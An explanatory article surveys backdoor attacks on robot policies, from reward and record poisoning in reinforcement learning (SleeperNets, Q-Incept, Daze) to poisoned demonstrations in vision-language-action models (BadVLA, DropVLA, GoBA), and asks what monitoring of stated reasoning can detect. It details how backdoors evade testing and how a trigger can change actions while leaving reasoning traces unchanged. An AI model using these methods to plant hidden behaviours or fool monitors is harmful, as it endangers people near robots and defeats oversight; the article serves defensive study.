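# Backdoored robot policies and what monitoring their stated reasoning can catch

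## What a backdoored robot policy is

A robot *policy* is the function, today nearly always a neural network, that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A backdoored policy behaves normally until a particular condition, the *trigger*, occurs, and then carries out a behaviour that an attacker trained into it, the *backdoor*. The trigger can be an object on the table, a patch in the camera image, a word in the instruction or a sequence of events.

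In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy for a simulated robot arm that normally picked up a named grocery item and put it in a basket. They added demonstrations to the training data, about one in ten of the total, in which a box with a toxic-material label stood on the table. The instruction stayed the same, but the arm moved the box to the right-hand side of the work surface instead. They then trained π0, an openly available robot model, on the mixture. With no box in view, the policy completed 99.1% of the grocery tasks, against 98.8% for an ordinary π0, so a buyer who tested it without the box would have found nothing wrong. With the box in view, it never completed the task it was given, and in 98.1% of runs it moved the box to the right-hand side.

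### Observations, actions and rewards

A robot policy runs in a loop. At each time step it receives an *observation* and returns an *action*. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes an observation as one or more camera images, often with readings of the robot's joints and gripper. For a single arm, an action is typically seven numbers: three for how far to shift the hand, three for how far to turn it, and one for the gripper. Many policies return an *action chunk*, a short block of consecutive actions, and the robot executes several of them before the next observation. One complete run of a policy on a task is a *rollout*.

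The standard mathematical frame for this loop is the *Markov decision process*. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines it for robots as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the next state from the present state and action, a time limit, a distribution of starting states, and a *reward*, a number that scores what happens. "Markov" means that the present state and action are all that is needed to predict the next state. A camera rarely shows the whole state, so the policy has to work from observations, which makes the process *partially observable*. In a manipulation task, the reward is often just 1 if the soup is in the basket and 0 if it is not.

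There are two main ways to train a policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts and collects rewards, and training maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *imitation learning*, or behaviour cloning, people steer the robot through the task, and training makes their recorded actions more probable given the recorded observations. It does this by minimising the loss $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $o_{\le t}$ is the observations so far and $l$ is the instruction.

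Neither objective includes a test of whether a reward is legitimate or a demonstration is honest. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives the example of an insider who adjusts a driving agent's rewards so that it ignores stop signs whenever a certain sticker is nearby. The training algorithm still works correctly in that case, because it finds the policy that scores best on the rewards it was given.

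### The formal definition

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, state the definition in two lines. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $f_\delta(x)$ the same input with the trigger $\delta$ added. Let $\pi^{cl}$ be a clean policy and $\pi^{tar}$ the behaviour the attacker is after. A backdoored policy $\pi^{bd}$ satisfies

$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

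The dot stands for all possible actions, so both lines compare whole probability distributions over actions. Some triggers, such as a patch in the corner of an image, fit into a single observation. Others unfold over several time steps, in which case $x$ has to stand for a stretch of recent history.

The first condition makes a backdoor hard to find. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) contrasts it with cruder data poisoning, which changes behaviour indiscriminately and so shows up in any decent test. The "≈" doesn't specify how close the match must be. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a maximum error rate on clean inputs and a minimum rate of attacker-chosen behaviour on triggered ones. They also point out a difficulty peculiar to robots: there are many good ways to pick up a can, so there is no single correct trajectory to compare against. In practice,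 researchers count completed tasks, which is a looser test than the formula.

The target behaviour need not be a meaningful goal. *TMT* (2026) illustrates one task, putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, under three planted backdoors. In the first, the arm drifts away from the objects. In the second, it carries off a "toxic box", as in the opening case. In the third, it approaches correctly, but then the gripper opens. An attack is *untargeted* if it is meant only to spoil the task and *targeted* if it is meant to produce a specific outcome.

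### Two success rates, and several ways to compute one of them

The *clean success rate* is the share of tasks a policy completes when no trigger is present. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered runs that show the attacker's intended behaviour. The clean rate is straightforward, but papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities.

Suppose a hypothetical policy is tested in 100 rollouts without the trigger and 100 with it. Without the trigger, it completes the task in 95 rollouts, so its clean success rate is 95%. With the trigger, 60 rollouts end with the box where the attacker wanted it, 35 fail in some other way, and 5 complete the original task.

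*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) would score a targeted attack at 60%, counting only the 60 rollouts that did what the attacker wanted. Its untargeted rate counts every failure, which gives 95%. It scores attacks meant to freeze the arm separately, by the share of trials in which the arm stays still. *SilentDrift* (2026) uses the relative drop from clean performance, $(95-5)/95$, or 94.7%. *BadVLA* (2025) also compares the policy with an unpoisoned baseline. If that baseline completes 96 of 100 tasks without the trigger and 94 with it, the rate is $(1 - 5/94) \times (95/96)$, or 93.7%. The same robot can therefore have an attack success rate of 60% or about 95%, depending on the measure.

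The gap is just as wide in real results. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned OpenVLA, another open model, the triggered policy failed its assigned task in 98.9% of runs on average (the untargeted measure), but carried the box all the way to the chosen place in only 58.4% (the targeted measure). In most of the remaining runs, the arm reached for the box but fumbled it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues warn that the untargeted rate also counts failures unrelated to the attack. In their trials on a physical arm, one backdoored policy completed only 60% of its clean tasks. Such a policy would score 40% on the untargeted measure even if the trigger did nothing, so an untargeted attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the clean success rate.

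### Three things a backdoor is not

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the input of a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a small change $\delta$, below some size bound, that that model mishandles. To create a backdoor, the attacker instead picks a trigger and trains the model to respond to it. The trigger can therefore be an ordinary object such as a mug or a box, whereas adversarial patches tend to be garish. Training the model also lets the attacker teach the robot new actions, which is why Li, Zhao and colleagues prefer backdoors when the target is a long, specific sequence of actions.

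In a *jailbreak*, which also happens at run time, someone words an instruction so that the model does what it would otherwise refuse to do. *StepTrigger* (2026), which studies legged robots, distinguishes jailbreaks, where the attacker manipulates the input directly, from backdoors, where the model was compromised before anyone switched the robot on. You can tell a backdoor from both by showing the trigger to a clean copy of the same model, where it should have little effect.

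Robot policies without a backdoor also fail for ordinary reasons, including a new object on the table. In the *BadVLA* experiments, adding a red mug to the scene lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate from 98.3% to 95.0% on some task sets. Larger changes do far more damage. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) moved cameras and changed the robot's starting pose, and success fell from 95% to below 30%. Newer models hold up better, but their success rates still fall substantially. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that drops from 96.75% to 80.03% under the same family of changes. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which uses a different set of disturbances, NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 drops from 95.00% to 57.38%.

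A backdoor can be mistaken for ordinary failure. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a policy for a real FANUC factory arm that sorts screws by colour. The triggers were common workshop objects, and the planted behaviour was to drop the screw while lifting it. The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 runs without the trigger, and the attack succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with it. Every motion stayed within the arm's physical limits. To someone on the factory floor, the attack looks like an ordinary failure, because the arm sometimes fails without the trigger too. The sign of an attack is that the drops depend on the trigger, and an observer can see this only by knowing or guessing what the trigger is.

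### What different robots leave for a monitor to read

Robots controlled by large models differ in how much they write down, and this decides what a monitor can check.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning write no text for a monitor to inspect. Neither does a plain *vision-language-action model* (VLA), such as π0 or OpenVLA, which is built on a vision-language model and turns images and an instruction into robot actions. A monitor can still inspect the camera images, the instruction, the actions and the activations inside the network.

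Other systems put a language model above a separate controller. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a general reasoning model receives camera images, reasons in words, and writes the next change in the hand's position, in centimetres and radians. Conventional software then works out the joint angles and moves the arm. A monitor can read both the reasoning and the command. If the controller isn't compromised, a backdoor in the language model can affect the arm only through the command, but it may leave the reasoning unchanged. *StepTrigger* describes the analogous danger for a compromised planner that picks waypoints, and *BEAT* plants visual backdoors in agents built on vision-language models, which then pursue the attacker's plan over many steps.

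A *reasoning VLA* falls between these designs. It writes a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces before it acts (also called its chain of thought), and then generates low-level actions conditioned on that text. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a version whose trace lists the steps of the task, what the robot has finished, and what it needs to do now. The same network then produces the motion. The text may clearly say "pick up the soup", but the actions that follow are numbers from a different output head, and no independent controller makes them follow the text. The paper shows a model with no backdoor that writes the correct plan for picking up the soup and then grasps the cream cheese.

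### LIBERO, the test bench behind most of the numbers

Most measurements of these attacks and defences come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that Liu and colleagues built to study how robots keep learning new tasks without losing old ones. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the simulated arm. The simulator counts a task as successful when certain logical conditions are met, such as the bowl being on the plate.

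Robot-security papers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. In *Spatial*, the robot must tell two identical bowls apart by their positions. *Object* varies the item to pick up, *Goal* varies what to do in a fixed scene, and *Long*, also called LIBERO-10, has tasks with more steps. A common protocol runs each task 50 times, which gives 500 rollouts per suite and 2,000 in all. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) runs clean and triggered rollouts from the same starting states, which makes the comparison more precise. With 500 rollouts, a success rate near 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. With only ten rollouts, as on the FANUC arm, a score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

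Policies can do well on LIBERO by memorizing it. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models with more than 90% success on the standard tasks fell to 0% when the objects, layouts and instructions changed. Some kept making the grasping motion after the target object was replaced with an irrelevant one. Tang and colleagues report that a π0.5 model (the successor to π0) trained on LIBERO demonstrations succeeds in 0.75% of episodes when given a new task in a familiar scene. Their reasoning model succeeds in 57.4%, although it reaches only 74.4% on standard LIBERO. A high clean success rate on LIBERO is therefore good evidence that a backdoor has left the familiar tasks intact, but much weaker evidence of how the policy or its backdoor would behave in a real kitchen.

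### The question for a reader of the text

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write a policy that reasons before it acts as a product of two steps:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

The model first writes the trace $z$ from the observation $o$, then produces the action $a$ from both the trace and the observation. Because the action also depends directly on the observation, a trigger in the camera image can change the action without changing the trace. This still meets the definition of a backdoor, which only constrains actions.

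If an attacker gets the policy to write the same traces with the trigger as without it, then any alarm computed from the text alone has a *detection rate* (the share of triggered rollouts in which it fires) equal to its *false alarm rate* (the share of trigger-free rollouts in which it fires). This holds only until the first wrong movement. After that, the next camera image shows the arm reaching for the wrong object, and the next trace may or may not mention it. A monitor that also has the camera images or the actions has more information from the start. The question is what a reader of the text alone can still learn, and whether it comes early enough to stop the arm.

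## How backdoors enter policies trained by reinforcement learning

Most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning change the training problem and leave the learning algorithm alone. The attacker picks a *target action* and makes it earn the most reward in every state that contains the trigger, without changing the best behaviour in other states.

To put this in symbols, let the *return* of a rollout be the discounted sum of its rewards. Write $V(s)$ for the return a policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ for the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$. Let $M$ be the honest training problem, $M'$ the altered one, $\delta(s)$ the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $a^+$ the target action. The attacker wants

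$$\arg\max_a Q^{M'}(\delta(s), a) = a^+ \quad\text{and}\quad V^{M'}(s) = V^{M}(s)$$

for every ordinary state $s$. The first condition plants the backdoor and the second hides it. Some attacks meet only a weaker form of the second, in which the best policy for $M'$ is also a best policy for $M$.

### A task with one decision

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) compares attacks on a tiny task. At the start, the policy can go or stop. Going leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and stopping ends the run with no reward. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is $0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 9$ for going and 0 for stopping, so any competent learner goes. The attacker wants a policy that stops when the trigger is in view.

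The obvious method is to reward the behavior the attacker wants. Suppose that in triggered states the attacker sets the immediate reward to $c$ for stopping and $-c$ for going. Stopping is then worth $c$ and going is worth $9 - c$, so the attack works once $c$ exceeds 4.5. At $c = 5$, stopping is worth 5 and going is worth 4. In the ordinary start state, going is still worth 9 and stopping 0. But the more going is worth, the larger $c$ has to be. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going is worth 99 before the penalty, so $c$ has to exceed 49.5.

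The attacks below differ mainly in what the attacker has to control. The attacker may run the training for the victim, break into the victim's training computer, supply one piece of software, tamper with the finished model or write the simulator.

### Attackers who run the training

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) first demonstrated backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. They used fixed rewards, +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, on policies that played six Atari video games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner of the screen. Their "strong" attacker, such as a company that trains models for clients, could change observations, actions and rewards, while their "weak" attacker, who supplies only a tampered training environment, could not change actions.

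The targeted attacks could succeed with a trigger in 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The resulting policies chose the target action in 99% to 100% of triggered states. In the game Breakout, with the trigger constantly on screen, the strong attacker's policy lost a life after 24 states on average, while an untampered policy lasted 723. Without the trigger, the strong attacker's policy lasted 660 states and the untampered one 613, a gap well within the normal variation between games.

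This research usually defines attack success rate as the share of triggered states in which the policy picks the target action, or its average probability of doing so. That differs from the share of triggered rollouts that end as the attacker intended. A rate near 100% shows that the attacker controls the policy's choices, but the amount of damage depends on the task.

Someone has to insert a patch into the policy's input to set off a TrojDRL backdoor. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) removed that requirement by using an opponent's behavior as the trigger. Their policies controlled simulated bodies in two-player games, and the trigger was the opponent standing still briefly. The attacker is a model developer who controls all of the policy's training and hands over the finished product. Wang and colleagues first trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible by reversing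 the reward and adding a penalty for every step. They then trained one network to imitate a winning policy in ordinary games and the losing policy after the trigger. The network needs memory because the trigger ends long before the game is lost.

In a race between four-legged bodies, the backdoored policy won 49.9% of games without the trigger, close to the 51.0% of a normal policy, and 23.8% with the trigger. The backdoor was less well hidden in sumo, where the policy won 28.1% of games without the trigger, compared with 35.5% for a normal policy, and 10.9% with the trigger. The normal policies' figures come from games against other normal policies, so they don't show how a normal policy would do against an opponent that freezes for a moment.

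### Attackers who edit the training record

Adding a fixed bonus to the reward in triggered states can also harm a policy's ordinary behaviour, because the policy can collect more bonuses by taking longer to finish its task. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves this for a task with a fast and a slow route to the finish, where the bonus gives the slow route the higher total reward.

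In one kind of attack, the attacker has broken into the training computer. They wait until a training rollout is over, then edit the stored observations and rewards before the algorithm learns from them. Because they can see the whole rollout, they can estimate the value of later rewards and cancel it out.

In the go-or-stop task, going leads to a state worth 10, or 9 after discounting. The attacker therefore sets the triggered reward for going to −9, which brings its total to 0, and sets the reward for stopping to 1. The trigger now makes the start worth 1 instead of 9. If an earlier state leads to the start, the attacker adds $0.9 \times (9 - 1) = 7.2$ to the reward one step earlier, so that the earlier state keeps its old value. The proof in *SleeperNets* shows that this method satisfies both of the attacker's conditions in any task of this kind if the values are exact, though in practice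 the attacker has only estimates.

The attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six test environments, which included simulated driving, robot navigation and trading. Without the trigger, the poisoned policies earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned policy's return. On a highway-merging task, a version of TrojDRL that did not alter actions succeeded 57.2% of the time.

Rewards of −9 and 7.2 stand out in a task whose normal rewards are between 0 and 1. In the Atari game Q\*bert, which has the same normal range, the two older attacks produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. A one-line check would flag such values. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which disables the attack. After clipping to the range 0 to 1, stopping when the trigger is present is worth 1 and going is worth 9 again.

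Q-Incept, the attack in the *Adversarial Inception* paper, gets around this by rewriting actions as well. The attacker finds moments when the policy's action turned out well, adds the trigger to the stored observation, and records that the policy took the target action. In the example, the good outcome of going is recorded as the outcome of stopping. Stopping in a triggered state now appears to be worth $1 + 9 = 10$, against 9 for going, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. The policy learns from this false evidence that the target action is harmless, so once deployed it takes that action when the trigger appears, with the real consequences.

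Rathbun and colleagues tested all three attacks in seven environments, keeping the altered rewards within each environment's natural range. In the game Frogger, with the trigger in 0.3% of training steps, Q-Incept succeeded in 100% of triggered states, TrojDRL in 4.4% and SleeperNets in none. On highway merging, Q-Incept reached only 61.6%, even with the trigger in 10% of steps. Rewards in that task are always positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty, and a bad merge ends the run at once. Q-Incept's success also depends on the false actions. Without them, its success rate fell below 5% on a network-defence task where the full attack had reached 93.2%.

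### Tampered components and finished weights

Breaking into a training computer is difficult. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, studied other stages at which third parties could tamper with a policy. Their first attack, TrojanentRL, tampers with the *rollout buffer*, the software component that stores training experience until the algorithm learns from it. Developers download such components and seldom read the code. The tampered buffer inserts the backdoor during every training run, so retraining from scratch doesn't remove it unless the victim also replaces the buffer.

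Their second attack, InfrectroRL, modifies a finished policy instead of altering a training problem. The attacker edits a small number of the policy's weights so that a narrow path through the network responds to the trigger, then uploads the result under a name close to the original. This requires minutes of computing and no training data.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games. In every game, InfrectroRL produced the target action at least 99.25% of the time when the trigger was present, and kept between 85% and 100% of the original score when it was absent. TrojanentRL's attack success rate was at least 97% in three games and between 23% and 31% in the other three. Even its lowest rate, in Space Invaders, was enough to cut the average score by 78% when the trigger was present.

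### Daze, a simulator that never touches the reward

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all require the attacker to see or change the victim's rewards. A simulator's developer often can do neither, because widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the next state, and the victim's own code computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious simulator can still plant a backdoor without this access, using an attack called Daze.

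Occasionally during training, the simulator adds the trigger to what the policy observes. If the policy responds with the target action, the simulator discards that action, removes the trigger, and lets the policy choose again from the same situation. If the policy responds with anything else, it is "dazed" for a while, meaning that the simulator executes random actions instead of the policy's. The victim's code scores what actually happens in the simulation, and random actions usually score badly.

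In the go-or-stop task, a policy that stops in the triggered start state gets another turn in the ordinary start state, which is worth 9. A policy that goes gets a random action, which is "go" half the time and "stop" the other half, for an average of 4.5. The target action wins by 9 to 4.5 although every reward is honest. (This is the idealised version, in which the second turn costs no time.)

The argument depends on random behaviour being worse than deliberate behaviour. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy *reasonable* if it beats a random action in every state:

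$$V_\pi(s) > \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \mathcal{U}(A)}\, Q_\pi(s, a'),$$

where $\mathcal{U}(A)$ picks uniformly among all available actions. They assume that for any policy that isn't reasonable, some reasonable policy does strictly better from every state. Two theorems follow. A policy that is optimal in the tampered simulator must take the target action in every triggered state, and it must also be optimal for the honest task in ordinary states. The second follows almost directly from the first, because a policy that always takes the target action never gets dazed, so the tampering costs it nothing.

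The go-or-stop task violates the assumption at one point. After the policy has gone, every action earns a reward of 1, so random actions are as good as any others. A trigger shown then would teach the policy nothing, because ignoring it would not reduce the reward. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack still works despite such states, as long as a dazed policy may reach a state where the choice of action matters. This is nearly always true of a robot that has to balance, steer or avoid people, so the assumption rules out few tasks of practical interest.

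The theorems describe optimal policies, which real training only approximates, so the experiments have to show how close it comes. The table gives the results for continuous control, where actions are numbers such as wheel speeds. An attack counts as successful in a triggered state if every component of the action falls within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Return" is the average without the trigger, and all figures come from simulation.

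| Task | Success, Daze | Success, SleeperNets | Success, TrojDRL | Return, Daze | Return, SleeperNets | Return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1627.8 | 1511.3 | 1736.3 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 7.5% | 25.6% | 2321.5 | 1931.5 | 2085.4 |
| Reacher (arm) | 98.5% | 0.0% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.3 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (TurtleBot) | 92.3% | 99.8% | 65.5% | 226.7 | 158.6 | 238.4 |
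| Waiter (Fetch robot) | 93.2% | 74.5% | 5.4% | 392.7 | 404.3 | 441.3 |

Daze clearly works, but its lead over the older attacks is less certain than it looks in the table. SleeperNets and TrojDRL were built for tasks with a small set of discrete actions, and the Daze team had to adapt them to continuous ones. Their failures in the first three rows may come from that adaptation. The trigger in those rows is also artificial, an extra number appended to the sensor readings. On four Atari games, where the older attacks had the full access to rewards that they need, SleeperNets was the best of them and scored 100% on every game. Daze scored between 97.6% and 99.9% with far less access.

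Results varied somewhat with the learning algorithm. Those above are for PPO, a common method. With TD3, another standard method, Daze reached at least 99.5% on the three MuJoCo tasks. With DQN, an older method, it reached 74.1% on Breakout when the trigger appeared in 0.3% of steps and 90.1% when it appeared in 1%.

### From the simulator to real robots

The last two rows of the table are tasks that the team built in simulation and then reproduced with real machines. In Intersection, a small wheeled TurtleBot has to wait for a second TurtleBot to clear a crossing before it drives through. The target action is to accelerate forward. In Waiter, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away, and the target action is to accelerate while turning left. In both tasks the trigger is a plus-shaped object in front of the robot's depth camera. For the real trials, the team cut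 one out of foam and hung it from the ceiling. (Patches on the floor have also served as triggers for a TurtleBot.)

Intersection is the only continuous task where SleeperNets had a higher attack success rate than Daze, 99.8% against 92.3%. Without the trigger, however, the SleeperNets policy's return was 158.6, compared with 238.4 for the clean policy and 226.7 for Daze. Rathbun and colleagues conclude that this drop in performance would make SleeperNets easy to detect.

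That conclusion needs some care, because the averages cover only five training runs and the SleeperNets figure has a standard deviation of 137.7, against 2.1 for clean training. For example, four runs near 220 and one near −88 would produce almost exactly this mean and spread. In that case, most SleeperNets policies would have looked nearly normal and one would have been useless. On Waiter, SleeperNets kept slightly more of the clean return than Daze did, but its attack success rate was lower and varied widely between runs.

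The team then ran the Daze policies on the physical robots. The TurtleBot waited its turn and crossed safely without the foam shape, but when the shape was present it drove forward, almost without turning, and hit the other TurtleBot. In one video it begins to stop as it should, then the trigger comes into view and it drives on into the collision. The Fetch robot delivered its ball in the ordinary run, but in the triggered run it swung left, struck a wall and dropped the ball.

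According to Rathbun and colleagues, these are the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to carry over from a simulator to real robots. Their evidence is videos, plus speed recordings from two runs per task, and they give no attack success rate for the hardware. They also made the transfer as easy as they could, using rooms of nearly the same size in simulation and reality and plain walls to keep background objects out of view. The trials show that a backdoor planted in a simulator can cause a real collision, but they don't measure how often this would happen in a cluttered building.

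### Why ordinary tests miss these backdoors

A buyer normally tests a policy by measuring its return or clean success rate, which the attacker's second condition requires the backdoor to preserve. If the attack works as the theorems describe, the policy is optimal for the honest task, and no number of trigger-free runs will distinguish it from a clean one. Actual training doesn't fully achieve this, but the differences are often too small to distinguish from noise. Clean Hopper policies had an average return of 2085.4 with a standard deviation of 287, and policies with a Daze backdoor averaged 236 points higher.

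Testing in the tampered simulator is even less informative. The trigger appears there, and the policy responds with the target action, but the simulator discards that action. The TurtleBot therefore doesn't crash in testing, although it would crash in an environment that carried out its commands.

Triggers that unfold over time are even harder to find by accident. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) notes that a BackdooRL-style trigger can require a specific sequence of moves over tens or hundreds of steps. Standard evaluation is unlikely to include that sequence, so the paper's defence searches for it.

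Some of these backdoors reduce ordinary performance. The sumo policy's win rate was about seven percentage points lower than a normal policy's, and Daze reduced the Waiter policy's return by about a tenth. But to notice such a gap, the buyer needs a clean policy trained in the same way on the same task, and a victim who has only the tampered simulator can't train one.

These policies also produce no stated reasoning for a trace monitor to check. The TurtleBot policy, for example, converts a stack of eight depth images directly into two wheel speeds.

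## How backdoors enter vision-language-action models and language-model planners

Most vision-language-action models and language-model planners learn by imitation, so there is no reward for an attacker to tamper with. The attacker only has to get examples of the wrong behaviour into the training data, and ordinary training does the rest. In *AttackVLA*, their benchmark of attacks on robot models, Li and colleagues write the victim's objective as

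$$\min_\theta \; -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\log f_\theta(a_c \mid x_c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}\big[\log f_\theta(a_b \mid x_b)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ contains the clean demonstrations and $\mathcal{D}_b$ the poisoned ones, $x$ consists of the camera images and the instruction, and $a$ is the demonstrated action. The two terms need not conflict, because the trigger appears only in the poisoned inputs $x_b$, so the model can fit both by learning the backdoor as one more task.

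### Where the attacker gets in

Most robot builders start with a large model that someone else has trained. They download a *checkpoint*, a file of trained weights, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on demonstrations from their own robot. Some pay another company to do the training.

An attacker who supplies demonstrations has the least control. In GoBA, the toxic-box attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker publishes a dataset or helps to collect one, and never touches the model. LIBERO has only 50 demonstrations per task, so poisoning a tenth of the data takes five or six extra ones. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) succeeded by poisoning 0.31% of 432 demonstrations, which is one or two recordings. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* points out that OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 generate actions in different ways but all learn from demonstrations, so all four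 are vulnerable to poisoned ones.

A company that trains the model for a client has more ways to insert a backdoor. *BadVLA* assumes an attacker in this position, who can change the data, the loss function and the optimiser, but not the model's architecture.

A backdoor can enter a third way, through a published checkpoint. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie et al., 2024) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a general language model for driving or housework and uploads it to a site such as Hugging Face. Users adopt it because it does the job better than the general model. Nobody else sees the training data, so the attacker can poison as much of it as the backdoor needs. Users often fine-tune such a checkpoint again, which can weaken a backdoor, but an attack called INFUSE hides the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning hardly changes.

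### The planted behaviour decides what a monitor can see

The *Vision-Language-Action Safety* survey by Li and colleagues distinguishes aimless deviation, hijacking towards a target, and drift that builds up over time. For monitoring, it helps to divide hijacking further into one wrong low-level action, a different goal, and a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. These distinctions matter because an arm that flails leaves different evidence from one that puts away the wrong object.

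The table gives the main results for four attacks on VLAs. Figures in brackets are for the same model without the poison. DropVLA's figures are for LIBERO-Spatial, and the rest are averages over the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA's baseline differs between papers, so each attack is best compared with the baseline from its own paper.

| Attack | Planted behaviour | Model | Clean success | Attack success |
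|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, red mug | Task fails | OpenVLA | 96.7% (97.5%) | 97.8% |
| DropVLA, red dot | Gripper opens | OpenVLA | 99.2% of the unpoisoned rate | 98.7% |
| GoBA, toxic box | Arm moves another object | π0 | 94.9% (94.2%) | 97.0% |
| GoBA, toxic box | Arm moves another object | OpenVLA | 79.6% (76.5%) | 58.4% |
| BackdoorVLA, object and phrase | Arm performs a set sequence | OpenVLA | 87.6% | 75.4% |
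| BackdoorVLA, object and phrase | Arm performs a set sequence | SpatialVLA | 61.0% | 51.6% |
| BackdoorVLA, object and phrase | Arm performs a set sequence | π0-fast | 75.5% | 48.2% |

None of these models writes a reasoning trace, so the poisoned demonstrations contained images, instructions and actions but no reasoning.

### Making the task fail

BadVLA plants the backdoor in the *perception module*, the part of the network that turns camera images into internal representations for the rest of the network. The attacker first trains this module to keep its representations of ordinary images close to the original model's and to push those of triggered images far away. The attacker then freezes the module and trains the rest of the network on clean demonstrations only, so the robot is never taught a bad action. When the trigger appears, the rest of the network receives representations unlike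 any it was trained on, and its actions become incoherent.

The attacker therefore can't choose what the arm does instead. With a red mug as the trigger, OpenVLA completed no tasks on three LIBERO suites and 5% on the fourth. SpatialVLA, another open model, went from 70% to zero on three tasks in a different simulator. OpenVLA's success rate without the trigger fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is probably two rollouts out of 60, since all the reported LIBERO rates are multiples of one-sixtieth.

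*BadVLA* justifies this procedure partly by the failure of simpler ones. Two comparison attacks, which paired the trigger with random or extreme actions, left OpenVLA unable to complete any task, with or without the trigger. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to "gradient interference", a conflict between the benign and malicious objectives during training. Their method separates the two objectives and reaches a targeted success rate above 80% with 5% of the data poisoned. But DropVLA and GoBA poison only the data and still work well, probably because their poisoned actions are consistent, while random actions give the network no pattern to learn.

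Some attacks cause a more specific failure. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a trigger word makes a robot arm go to one fixed position, whatever the task, when it should be moving a Lego brick. The attack in *State Backdoor* (2026) also makes tasks fail, but its trigger is the robot's starting position.

Failure is easy to see in the robot's motion, but it can pass for an ordinary fault, as the FANUC arm's dropped screws could, and there is no attacker's goal to recognise.

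### One wrong action

DropVLA changes only the gripper command, which is one number in each action. In the poisoned demonstrations, a red dot appears in the corner of the image while the arm is holding something, and the recorded gripper command changes from closed to open. The backdoored arm works normally until it has lifted an object and the dot appears, and then it drops the object.

Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds after the dot appeared, and excluded rollouts in which the arm never lifted the object. They report a typical reaction time of 7 to 9 milliseconds, assuming 500 control steps per second. That assumption can't hold for a real arm, because at that rate the 220 steps allowed for a rollout would last less than half a second. The safer reading is that the gripper typically opened within three to five control steps.

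A trigger word was less reliable than the dot. When the poisoned instructions ended in "carefully" and the images were unchanged, the attack always worked at 5% poisoning, but its average success rate was 66.7% at 1.25% and 31.2% at 0.31%. Results varied so widely across the three training runs that the model must have learned the backdoor almost completely in some and hardly at all in others. When the training data contained both triggers, the model relied on the dot. Removing the dot cut attack success to 1%, while removing the word made no difference.

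The backdoor also carried over to new tasks. Xu and colleagues planted it with LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, and it still worked in 96.3% of valid rollouts on LIBERO-Goal. On a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, with a blue cube as the trigger, it worked in only 20% of 200 trials.

Everything can look normal until the robot drops the object, and by then it is too late to intervene. A monitor would have to judge whether opening the gripper makes sense at that moment and hold the command back if it doesn't. Xu and colleagues propose this as one defence.

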